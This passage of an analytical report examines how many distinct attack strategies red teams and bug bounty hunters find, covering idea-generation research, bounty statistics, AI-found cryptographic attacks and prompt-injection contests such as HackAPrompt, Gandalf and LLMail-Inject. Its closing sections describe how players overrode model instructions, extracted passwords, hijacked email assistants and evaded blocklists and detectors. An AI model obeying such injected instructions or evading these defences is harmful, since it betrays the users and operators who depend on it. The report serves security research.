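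The looser rule lowers the estimates by between 52% and 73%, with the smallest drop in the worked example, the 2008 product class. For new ventures, it gives about 580, which is less than half the lower limit of the strict rule's 95% interval. An estimate of how many strategies remain is therefore of little use without the rule for counting them.

Kornish and Ulrich also tested the assumption that all ideas are equally likely. When they used the observed frequencies instead, their estimates rose by only 4% to 10%. This is weaker support for the assumption than it seems. Their counts imply that no idea in the 2008 product collection came up more than twice under the strict rule, so the observed frequencies were already nearly equal. The test also can't account for ideas too rare to appear in the collection.

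Suppose there were really 2,000 ordinary ideas and another 10,000 that were each a hundred times less likely to come up. A sample of 290 would include about 14 of the rare ones, and the formula would still give a total of about 2,200 instead of 12,000. It is best to treat the estimates as minimums, and the ideas they leave out could be the ones that matter most to a red team.

### Are rare ideas worth having?

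Unusual product ideas were apparently no better than common ones. Between 10 and 20 classmates scored each idea from 1 to 10, and Kornish and Ulrich tested whether ideas in larger clusters of similar ideas scored differently. They ran two tests on each of the five collections. Ideas from larger clusters scored significantly higher in five of the ten tests and significantly lower in none. The differences were tiny, at most 0.06 points for each additional idea in the cluster, so it is safer not to conclude that common ideas were good.

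Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked potential customers how likely they were to buy products that students or GPT-4 had invented. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it.

This needs adjusting before it is applied to attacks. When ten students independently propose a better way to store cables, they show that many people want one. A flaw that ten testers find independently is one that outsiders will probably find too, so the owner should fix it first. But the owner could have fixed it after the first report, and the other nine reports don't improve the defence. Once the common flaws are fixed, the danger comes from attacks that few people think of, and a defence built from past attacks is likely to miss those.

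Some attacks are rare because they seldom work or because they take skills that few real attackers have, so rarity alone is no reason to rank an attack highly. But the scores for the students' ideas measure what appeals to customers, so a red team can't use them to justify ignoring strategies that only one tester found.

### Working apart and working together

The students worked alone, although people usually think of brainstorming as a group activity. Most experiments have found that people produce more ideas working separately than in a group. Alex Osborn, whose book popularised brainstorming, had claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with equal numbers of people working separately, whose ideas the researchers pooled after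 removing duplicates. The people working separately had more ideas in 18 of the experiments, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. Group members might leave the work to others, hold back for fear of criticism, or lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time. Telling people they would be assessed individually increased their output, but groups of four still averaged only 32 ideas, against 84 from four people working apart. Fear of criticism also reduced output, but it didn't explain the gap.

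In the last experiment they made people who were working alone wait for their turn. Students sat in separate rooms and had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Lights showed each of them when one of three others was speaking. These are the average numbers of different ideas for every four students:

| Condition | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear the others | 38 |
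| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Ordinary individual work | 106 |

Having to wait cut students' output by about half, whether or not they could hear anyone else. Each condition had only three sets of four students, but the gap is large. Lack of speaking time doesn't explain the gap, since students in the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of their sessions. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, that the delay between having an idea and saying it disrupts the thinking that produces the next one.

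Red teamers who type at their own screens don't have to take turns, so they can share a room without this loss. It can still occur in a planning meeting where one person speaks at a time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people develop ideas alone first and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

People working separately also repeat each other's ideas, because they can't see which ones others have already had. In the 2008 product class, only 19 of 290 ideas were repeats. Under the strict-rule projection, about 200 of the first 1,000 ideas and 1,400 of the first 3,000 would be repeats. A shared record could prevent many of these if people used it to avoid old ideas rather than copy them.

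Testers without a common record also can't build on each other's work. A student's product idea is complete on its own, but a tester's partial success may be what a colleague needs to get past the next defence. The capture–recapture model doesn't account for this, because it treats every idea as an independent draw. One compromise is to keep testers apart at first and let them see each other's finds once repeats become common. The finds from the separate phase would also give the organiser a cleaner estimate of how much remains to be found.

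### Crowds that use the same AI assistant

People working separately are no longer independent if they all ask the same chatbot for ideas. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a study in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, while Penn Today reports that the ideas of the group without it were all unique. Nine ChatGPT users separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025). Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the overlap was unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution".

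Terwiesch and colleagues returned to the task of inventing products under $50 for college students. They scored the diversity of a set of ideas as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings, so a higher score means more variety. Ideas from 50 students in a 2021 class scored 0.77. Ideas from GPT-4o scored 0.68 when the model listed them in batches of 100, but only 0.45 when each came from a new session.

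Separation therefore has opposite effects on people and models. Students working separately still draw on different experiences, whereas every new session of a model starts from the same point and tends towards the same likely answers. Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised the score to 0.76, as did giving GPT-4o a range of invented personas. The newest model in these comparisons is from February 2025, so current models may be more varied.

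In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) used the capture–recapture formula to estimate that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 unique ideas for the same kind of product, or 4,700 if it worked in several steps. Both figures are well above the 2,115 for Kornish and Ulrich's students, even though Meincke and colleagues found GPT-4's ideas less diverse than those of a human group. The likely reason is that the researchers counted two ideas as identical only if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.8. Two almost interchangeable clothing repair kits barely passed, at 0.82. In the longest runs, GPT-4 could also see its earlier ideas, so its draws weren't independent. These estimates can't show whether the students or GPT-4 would run out of ideas first.

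Programming is closer to red teaming than toy design is, because a solution has to work. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. Both groups found similar numbers of distinct approaches, but on algorithmic tasks the assisted programmers clustered around a few dominant ones. This was still true among correct solutions alone. If the same happened in a red team, common strategies would make up more of the attempts, and rare ones would take longer to find.

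*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from short, single sessions, so it doesn't show whether the ideas of people who use an assistant for months become even more alike or whether they learn to avoid this. How people use the assistant also seems to matter. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those who handed more of the work to AI and edited less got more generic results. A tester who has an assistant carry out an original idea may add more variety than one who asks it what to try. An organiser could check this by having testers record where each idea came from and comparing how often ideas from each source are repeated.

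## Bug bounties: fewer reports over time, and flaws left for AI to find

Unlike a classroom exercise, which ends when the students hand in their work, bug bounties run for years, while the owner keeps repairing the target and thousands of people compete for the money. Many run through platforms such as HackerOne, which advertise companies' programmes to outside security researchers and handle the payments. As a rule, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so nearly every paid report describes a new flaw, but not necessarily a new idea. Someone can collect fifty bounties by trying one familiar trick on fifty websites.

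### How quickly reports thin out

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes paid from the platform's launch in December 2013 to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of reports in their first weeks and then a long decline. The researchers normalised each programme's weekly counts so that large and small programmes could be compared, then took the median across all 35. The median falls roughly as *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the number of weeks since a programme's launch.

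The preprint gives this exponent as −0.40 ± 0.04 in the text but −0.34 in the graph's label. The published abstract of *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* gives 0.4. The difference matters little in practice, since the tenth week brings 40% as many reports as the first with 0.4 and 46% with 0.34.

If the weekly rate falls as *t*^(−0.4), the total after *T* weeks grows roughly as *T*^0.6. Doubling the length of a campaign therefore multiplies the total by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The table applies the weekly formula to an invented programme that receives 20 reports in its first week.

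| Weeks since launch | Reports that week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 114 |
| 26 | 5 | 215 |
| 52 | 4 | 336 |
| 104 | 3 | 520 |

The second year still brought in 184 reports, more than a third of the two-year total, although the rate had fallen from 20 a week to three by the end of it. An owner who looked only at the weekly rate might well conclude that the programme was finished. Because *T*^0.6 has no upper limit, the formula implies that the total will keep growing, though ever more slowly, but the data behind it cover little more than two years. Individual programmes also differ from the median. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

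Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, seem to reach a different conclusion from HackerOne data up to January 2019. They plotted the running totals of six programmes and described the rate of discovery after the initial rush as fairly constant. They suspect that the rush comes from automated tools, which quickly find common website flaws. The two results can be reconciled. In the invented programme, the weekly rate falls by 12 reports in the first nine weeks and by one in the second year, so most of its running total would look like a straight line on a chart. Six such charts can't show whether the rate of discovery is constant or still falling very gradually.

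### What one researcher finds, and what a crowd finds

Maillart and colleagues also counted each researcher's finds separately. The chance that a researcher makes a *k*-th find falls as *k*^(−1.85) within a given programme, but only as *k*^(−1.05) across all programmes together. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 researchers who have each made a first find, assuming the formulas hold from the start.

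| Number of finds | Researchers who get there in one programme | Researchers who get there across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 277 | 483 |
| 5 | 51 | 185 |
| 10 | 14 | 89 |
| 20 | 4 | 43 |

The middle column shows a shrinking group of participants, not one person running out of ideas. Only 28% of those with one find go on to a second, whereas 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. If everyone's chances fell with each success, the second percentage would be lower than the first. The likely explanation is that casual participants drop out early and leave the skilled and persistent ones, although people may also get better as they learn a company's systems.

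Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours researchers worked, and their model doesn't distinguish researchers who chose to quit from those who could find nothing more. They estimated the incentive to quit by multiplying the chance of reaching a *k*-th find by the total reward earned by then. Within one programme, later flaws pay more, but not enough to make up for the falling odds. This expected payoff falls as *k*^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it is 35% of its value at the first. Across programmes, it rises slightly, as *k*^0.19. A researcher who moves to another programme after a few finds may therefore be making a sensible financial decision.

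The right-hand column shows that many people who stop finding flaws in one programme go on finding them in others. The columns differ partly because two finds in each of five programmes add up to ten. More importantly, a researcher doesn't need new ideas to succeed on a new target. Maillart and colleagues mention that some researchers specialise in one type of vulnerability, which can exist in many products. They can earn bounties for years by using the same strategy at one company after another. The figures are evidence that researchers don't lose the ability to find flaws, but much weaker evidence that they keep inventing strategies.

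Bug bounty programmes with more researchers find more flaws per researcher. The number of flaws found grows as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers finds 12.6 times as many flaws, or about 26% more per person. If the additional researchers mostly repeated others' work, the exponent would be well below 1, because duplicates earn nothing.

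That result deserves some suspicion. Maillart and colleagues compared 35 different programmes with one another and didn't watch one programme grow. A large, famous company with dozens of products has more flaws and also attracts more researchers, so the two numbers would rise together even if extra people added little. Because the data came from rewards, someone who searched for a month and earned nothing probably doesn't appear in them at all. The small excess over 1 may not mean that researchers help one another, either. The share of researchers with more than *x* finds in a programme falls as *x*^(−1.63), which means that a few people find a great many flaws, and a large programme is more likely to have one of those people. (Even they have a limit, though the preprint puts it at about 40 bounties in the text and about 400 in a caption.)

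The security firm Positive Technologies reported that in 2025 its Standoff Bug Bounty platform gained 74% more users and 61% more reports, but only 34% more unique reports. Unique reports per user therefore fell by about 23%, even though the platform launched more than twice as many programmes as the year before. Many of the new users may have been beginners or may never have searched for flaws, so this doesn't contradict Maillart and colleagues outright. But it makes it unsafe to promise a client that doubling the number of researchers will double the number of flaws found.

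### Each tester as a new environment

Maillart and colleagues explain the contrast between the person and the crowd with an older theory from *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999). The theory starts with a puzzle about software reliability. If a flaw shows up in a share *E* of random tests, the chance that *t* tests all miss it is *e*^(−*Et*), which shrinks exponentially as *t* grows. But in large systems, the overall chance that the next test fails shrinks far more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t*, as Edward Adams had measured in the fault history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

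The answer to the puzzle is that a large program contains flaws of very different sizes. Suppose there are as many flaws that show up between once in 100 and once in 1,000 tests as between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000, and so on down the scale. The number of flaws with a rate near ε is then proportional to *k*/ε, for some constant *k*. Each is still there after *t* tests with probability *e*^(−ε*t*), and if it is, it makes the next test fail with probability ε. Adding up all the sizes gives

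∫ ε · (*k*/ε) · *e*^(−ε*t*) *d*ε = *k*/*t*.

The two ε's cancel, so common and rare flaws count equally. Testing removes the common flaws first, and slightly rarer ones then become the main cause of failure. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about as many flaws as the previous one, as in the straight lines that fuzzers produced on a logarithmic axis. Brady and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the failure rate stays close to *k*/*t* over a wide range even without this distribution of flaws. They call the result a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes the smallest number of flaws that would let the program pass the tests.

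The rate *E* depends on the tester as well as the flaw. People choose inputs according to their knowledge and habits, so each exposes the software to a different environment. If one in a million of Anna's tests would trigger a flaw, but one in a hundred of Ben's would, then after 1,000 tests each, Anna has a 0.1% chance of having found it and Ben is almost certain to have done so. From Anna's long run of clean results, the owner can conclude that the software is safe from people who test as she does, but can learn very little about what Ben would find.

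This matters for red teams because it implies that when one tester reaches diminishing returns, a different one should find flaws quickly at first. Drawing on experience at a software company, Brady and colleagues report that a debugging team improves a product quickly and then stalls, and that the next tester often finds important flaws soon afterwards. They give no figures for this. They also argue that different testers should work in parallel instead of one after another, because each will then find flaws more often.

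Bounty reports fall more slowly than the *k*/*t* law predicts. If the invented programme's reports fell as 1/*t* instead of *t*^(−0.4), it would have 91 reports after one year and 105 after two, so the second year would add 15% instead of 55%. More testing alone would not explain the difference. Under the *k*/*t* law, the total number of finds grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so even if the total number of tests grew as the square of time, weekly finds would still fall as 1/*t*. New researchers with different habits or new code with new flaws probably kept replenishing the supply of flaws to find. Maillart and colleagues suggest that people may also put tasks off and work through them in order of priority, so some finds arrive late.

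They slightly overstate their result when they call it a validation step for the theory. Brady and colleagues would predict a limit on what each person finds, but that limit would also appear if researchers with plenty of ideas left moved to easier targets.

### Did the researchers leave?

Maillart and colleagues used a regression on 1,212 monthly observations to predict how many reports a programme receives in a month from its age, its popularity, the bounties it pays and the number of other programmes that open that month. In the version that compares each programme with itself over time, each new launch is associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at a programme that has itself just opened. The other three versions give estimates of 1.2 to 2.3 fewer, and all four estimates are statistically significant. The version that compares each programme with itself also links higher bounties at new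 programmes to fewer reports at old ones, but this result is significant only at the weak 10% level.

When a new programme launches, older programmes lose fewer reports than younger ones. The loss shrinks by about 0.08 reports for every month of a programme's age, so it disappears after about 16 months. The researchers had expected older programmes to lose the most, since their easy flaws are gone. Perhaps the people who chase new launches have already left an old programme, and those who remain know it too well to want to start again elsewhere.

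The effect of competition also looks small next to that of age. Three launches in one month would take fewer than four reports from a brand-new programme, while the coefficient for age implies that after a year the programme receives about 45 fewer reports a month. But that coefficient covers everything that changes as a programme gets older, including the loss of researchers who left for the previous year's launches and never returned. The regression shows that researchers switch programmes, but not how much each possible cause contributes to the rest of the decline.

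Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, tested the same question with much better data. They had over 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020, including reports to private programmes, which only invited researchers may join. They point out that Maillart and colleagues may have reversed cause and effect, because companies may sign up when they see existing programmes doing well. That would tend to hide a harmful effect of new launches rather than create one. To avoid this problem, Sridhar and Ng used publicly reported data breaches to predict how many companies would join, reasoning that news of breaches persuades boards to pay for a bounty. They found that new programmes had no significant effect on old ones. However, the estimates are slightly negative with a wide margin of error, and Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in that result.

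Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, when the median programme received four. The effect is statistically significant only when each programme is compared with itself over time, which would make sense if the oldest programmes belong to companies that researchers find unusually attractive. Sridhar and Ng attribute the decline to flaws becoming harder to find, and suggest that a company can soften it by opening more of its code to researchers. They could not test that suggestion because they had no measure of how much code each programme covered.

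Raising bounties does little, on average, to reverse the decline in reports. Sridhar and Ng's estimates imply that doubling the bounty raises the number of valid reports by 7% to 15%, although HackerOne's managers told them that the best researchers care more about pay than beginners do. In 2024, Google raised its rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200%. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), it then received more high-value reports, partly from veterans who redirected their attention and partly from top researchers who were new to the programme. The veterans can't have exhausted their ideas for Google's products if higher rewards were enough to produce more.

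A programme's reports can also slow down because two or three prolific people leave or take a break, even if everyone else keeps working as usual. Walshe and Simpson found that 100 people had submitted 40,690 of HackerOne's roughly 72,000 reports, and that five of them had submitted almost 10% of the total.

### How often two people find the same flaw

How often researchers report the same flaws is a more direct clue. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied this overlap in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid security reports covering 14 years of Chromium and 6,066 covering just over ten years of Firefox. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different people had reported it. They separated stable releases, which the public uses,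 from development releases, which mostly testers use.

| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to patch | Flaws that someone found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.4% |

Around nine flaws in ten had only one finder. Atefi and colleagues cite earlier, much smaller studies with similar results. Andy Ozment found that 7.7% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins had been independently rediscovered, though that was only 14 cases, and Finifter and colleagues estimated a rate of about 4.6% for browsers. Herr and colleagues argued that the true rate was higher than the 1% to 9% in the literature.

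Such a small overlap implies, by capture–recapture reasoning, that most flaws haven't been found. But the figures probably understate how often researchers would find the same flaws independently. Once the owner patches a flaw, nobody can find it again, and patching took 12 days on average in Chromium's development releases. Researchers who suspect that someone else has already reported a flaw also have little reason to report it, because they won't be paid.

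Chromium's stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and flaws in them stayed open 6.5 times as long, yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testers have already removed the easy ones during development. This is good evidence that bounty reports slow down at least partly because fewer easy flaws remain, which would happen even if researchers stayed as inventive as ever.

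Rediscoveries also cluster soon after the first report. The chance that someone rediscovers an unpatched Chromium flaw is about 1% on the day after that report, and falls roughly as *t*^(−0.7), where *t* is now the number of days since the report. By day 100 it is about 0.04%. A small pool of easy flaws, which several people find within days, and a much larger pool of hard ones that can stay hidden for years would produce this pattern. The daily chances add up to roughly a one-in-ten chance of a second finder for a flaw that stays open for 100 days. That finder can be an attacker, so rediscovery is a security risk as well as a nuisance for the people processing reports.

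Atefi and colleagues also considered whether the early peak might come from researchers saving up flaws from development releases and reporting them all once the stable version comes out, which would make sense if flaws in stable versions paid better. They checked the reward rules and found no sign of higher rewards for those flaws. They left open the possibility that people find flaws soon after a programmer introduces them, because everyone looks at new code at the same time.

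The flaws found also depend on who is searching. Reports from inside Google and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, differed significantly from outside reports in the type of flaw, its severity and the part of the browser it affected. For Chromium, the most common type in internal reports was code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after releasing it. This supports the idea that each group brings its own environment. But the internal reports include the output of automated tools, so part of the difference may be between people and machines. The categories of flaw are also too broad to show whether any particular outsider had a new idea.

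### 2026: had the flaws run out?

The bounty studies can't show whether few flaws were left or people had stopped finding the ones that remained. In 2026, AI models, which work differently from people, also began searching for flaws on an enormous scale.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models. These numbers are strong evidence that the world's software still had many discoverable flaws at the end of 2025.

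These counts don't settle the question for any particular program, however. A vulnerability record gives the date when someone reported a flaw, which may be a week or twenty years after a programmer introduced it. A surge in new code would also raise the count, even if the old code had no flaws. Search effort rose too, and a company that runs a model over its entire codebase every night will find flaws that its engineers could have found if they had been assigned to look. Showing that human searchers left flaws behind requires a target that stayed the same while experts examined it.

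HAWK comes close to that. It is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers include researchers from Leiden and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

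HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a grid if they could find it efficiently. Nobody had worked out whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry within reach until the model found one. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions intended for real use remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as promised, and HAWK's main attraction was its compactness. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

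The symmetry is a property of the grid itself, so the flaw was there throughout the two years in which experts were looking for weaknesses, and new code can't explain its discovery. It is harder to say whether the experts had run out of ideas.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, thinks the attack needed thoroughness more than originality. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he writes that it extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. He adds that too few people have studied problems of this kind for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. On this account, the reviewers had most of what they needed but too little time to try every combination. Two years without new findings in a small field may therefore reflect less searching than a busy month on a popular bounty.

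Anthropic ran several copies of the model as separate workers that could exchange messages. One worker rejected the key idea as infeasible, and then a second found a way to make it work. In a red team's log, the first attempt would look like a dead end, and a manager who told everyone to avoid ideas already on record would have missed the attack. One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, supervised the work, mainly by advising on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use.

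Anthropic's second result concerns AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Cryptographers often practise on weakened versions of it, and the best attack of its type on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds dated from 2013. The model's early runs ended with messages saying there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it to keep going and look for something new, and repeated this several times over the next few days. It eventually produced an attack that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Green considers this a modest improvement, since the attack remains hopelessly impractical and is hard to check. But the early messages were wrong in the same way as the students' expectation that they would run out of ideas long before they did.

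A company chose to publish these two successes, and both come from mathematics, where a target can stay the same for decades, whereas most bounty targets change every week. Anthropic also says that the model found vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software it examined, including major cryptographic libraries, but does not say how old they were. When a model reports a batch of flaws, a bounty owner can usually use the version history to find out when each one entered the code. If a flaw was already there when human reports declined, the researchers either missed it or never looked for it, and logs of their hours, if anyone kept them, would help to show which.

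## Capture-the-flag contests: fixed puzzles and many attackers

Capture-the-flag contests mostly avoid two problems with bounties, whose owners keep changing the target and seldom know how long anyone searched. The organisers set everyone the same puzzles, log every attempt, including failures, and check automatically whether an attack worked. Traditionally, each puzzle hides a secret called a flag. In contests on AI models, players may have to extract a password from a chatbot, make a model print a set phrase, or trick an assistant into sending an email.

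The drawback is that a contest with ten puzzles can't record an eleventh solved puzzle, so the count has to level off even if the players still have plenty of ideas. The scoreboard also doesn't show how players solved a puzzle, so 100 solves could reflect one strategy or 100. To study creativity, an analyst needs to know how many distinct solutions players find for each puzzle, whether they still find new ones late in the contest, and how much of the work a few players do.

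Four large collections of attempts contain some of this information. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which players had to override a model's instructions. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a five-week trial of Gandalf, an online game from the company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of the same name in which players wrote emails meant to hijack an AI assistant when it read them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 400 days on Crucible, a practice platform run by the researchers' employer, Dreadnode.

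| Contest | Dates | Players | Attempts | Puzzles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | May–June 2023 | over 2,800 | about 602,000 | 10 | Players solved nine within days and never solved the tenth |
| Gandalf trial | October–November 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | 6 levels in 3 settings | At most 1% of players beat the last level |
| LLMail-Inject, phase 1 | December 2024–February 2025 | 621 | 370,724 | 40 | Under 1% of attempts fully succeeded |
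| LLMail-Inject, phase 2 | March–April 2025 | 218 more | 90,916 | 24 | Nobody beat all the defences together on the stronger model |
| Crucible | February 2024–March 2025 | 1,674 | 214,271 | 30 | Players solved 49% of the puzzles they tried |

None of the four papers reports how the novelty of attacks changed over time, though each reports a different measure that comes close.

### Solved in days, then shortened for weeks

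HackAPrompt's players solved nine of its ten puzzles in the first few days. The tenth allowed only emojis and may have no solution. A chart of solved puzzles would therefore have gone flat in the first week and stayed flat. The players kept working because the score also rewarded short prompts. A successful prompt earned the puzzle's difficulty, from 1 to 10, multiplied by 10,000 minus the prompt's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and twice that if it beat ChatGPT. (The formula in the paper has 100,000, but its worked example and the players' scores only fit 10,000.)

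The winning team's report shows the effect of this incentive. The team's first solution to the ninth puzzle ran to more than 4,000 tokens and scored less than 108,000 points. The team then found a different approach that needed about 950 tokens, which raised the score to roughly 163,000. They trimmed that prompt by hand to about 500 tokens, then used a script to cut it to 227, which scored 175,914 points. Most of the extra points came from the new approach and the rest from pruning, which would fill a log with hundreds of different prompts that all use the same strategy.

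Schulhoff and colleagues come closest to tracking novelty when they plot prompt length over time. The length spiked several times and fell before the deadline. They suspect that the spikes came from players discovering a technique that needs very long prompts, and that the fall came from last-minute trimming. A new technique that fits into an ordinary sentence would not show up in this plot.

The contest also shows how an idea can spread without anyone publishing it. The site displayed teams' scores on each puzzle, and the second-placed team wrote a script that calculated the length of a prompt from its score. When a rival entered a solution of 4,042 tokens, the team guessed the trick from that number alone. Within a couple of hours it had its own version, which it soon cut to 4,041 tokens. An analyst who treated the two entries as independent finds would conclude that the strategy was easy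 to think of. The same team later ran all its old prompts against the other puzzles and got shorter solutions to two of them, again without a new strategy.

This team said it was exhausted after two weeks and put little effort into the extra week the organisers added. The winners spent their last days writing many scripts for the tenth puzzle, which looked unsolvable. By then both teams had nearly stopped improving their scores, the first because it was tired and the winners because they had moved to a puzzle that did not add to their score.

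Schulhoff and colleagues list 29 attack techniques, drawn partly from earlier literature and partly from the contest. They had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts by technique, and its labels matched theirs about 75% of the time. With that many errors, a count of techniques that appear only once would be close to useless. The main dataset also can't be used to trace how individual players' ideas developed, because its 560,161 practice prompts carry no player ID.

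### 208,095 prompts or 12 strategies

LLMail-Inject has better records because its organisers published a timestamp and a team number for every submission. Of the 461,640 submissions, 208,095 are unique, meaning only that no two of them have exactly the same text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the unique prompts by the words they contain. One method, k-means, produced 500 groups, the 20 largest of which held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each. They conclude that even the most common strategies account for only a small part of the data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because k-means produces as many groups as the analyst asks for, and grouping by words can split one strategy into several groups if players phrase it differently. Another method, which doesn't require the analyst to set the number of groups, produced 198 and left 92,615 prompts, or 45%, outside all of them.

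They also had GPT-5.4 read the successful attacks from the second phase and list the techniques, and it found 12 families. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since the groups cover all the prompts and the families cover only some of the successes. But the gap between 500 and 12 is so large that the sameness threshold probably affects the count more than anything the players did. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new prompts based on the 12 families, and 90 of them worked against GPT-5.4-mini. All 90 could count as unique attacks, although presumably none used a new strategy.

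The contest's second phase was close to a test of whether players could find new attacks. The organisers added a blocklist that rejected attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them, so players had to write attacks that differed at least in wording. In the first phase, 25,323 unique prompts, about 15% of the total, made the assistant call its email tool. In the second, 3,688 did, or just under 10%. Players evidently hadn't run out of prompts that could influence the model, but these counts include attacks that a defence caught, so some may be near-copies that the blocklist was meant to stop. The organisers strengthened several other defences at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the blocklist.

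A better clue comes from running the same detectors on both sets of attacks:

| Detector | Share of phase 1 attacks caught | Share of phase 2 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60% | 43% |
| TaskTracker, original version | 76% | 90% |
| Language model as judge | 99% | 97% |

The text classifier, which looks for features of known attacks, missed more of the later ones. TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task, caught more of them. The later attacks apparently used new wording but affected the model in much the same way as earlier ones. Players may also have changed their attacks mainly to adapt to a newer version of the text classifier, which would be a narrow sort of creativity.

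A researcher could draw a discovery curve for this contest by labelling the strategies in the roughly 3,000 prompts that both called the tool and got past the defences. The team numbers would also allow separate curves for new and returning teams.

Pfister and colleagues sorted the Gandalf attacks into nine broad categories, such as persuasion and asking for a partial answer. They note that players often submit several similar variants of one attack, so they also released a smaller dataset with only each player's last prompt on each level. It has about 36,000 prompts, so almost seven in eight prompts in the full set were earlier tries. The closest they come to measuring novelty over time is comparing each category's success across levels. But each level has different defences, so a change in tactics may only mean that the old ones had stopped working.

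Their comparison of settings is more useful. Telling the chatbot to disregard its instructions worked about 20% of the time when it answered general questions and about 50% when its only job was to summarise text. A strategy that seems exhausted on one target can still work well on another, as bounty hunters who move between companies already know.

### Long runs of failure

Most Gandalf players got stuck or gave up before the end. The table covers the general setting, with all three models in the trial in the middle column and only GPT-4 in the right-hand column.

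| Level | Players who solved it | Average prompts per success, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, no defence | 89.3% | 1.4 |
| Weak instructions | 62.4% | 4.7 |
| Three middle levels | 24.4% solved all three | 14 to 34, depending on the level |
| All defences together | 0.7% | 86.6 |

The averages leave out everyone who failed, so they understate how much work the harder levels took. They also come from a shrinking and increasingly skilled group. The game had been online for 17 months before the trial began, so some players may have arrived with other people's solutions, which would make inventing a solution look faster than it is.

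Teams in LLMail-Inject often needed far more attempts. Those that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success on a puzzle. The average was 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the language model that judged each email. A few very persistent teams probably pull the average for the judge up, since the standard deviation is 948.

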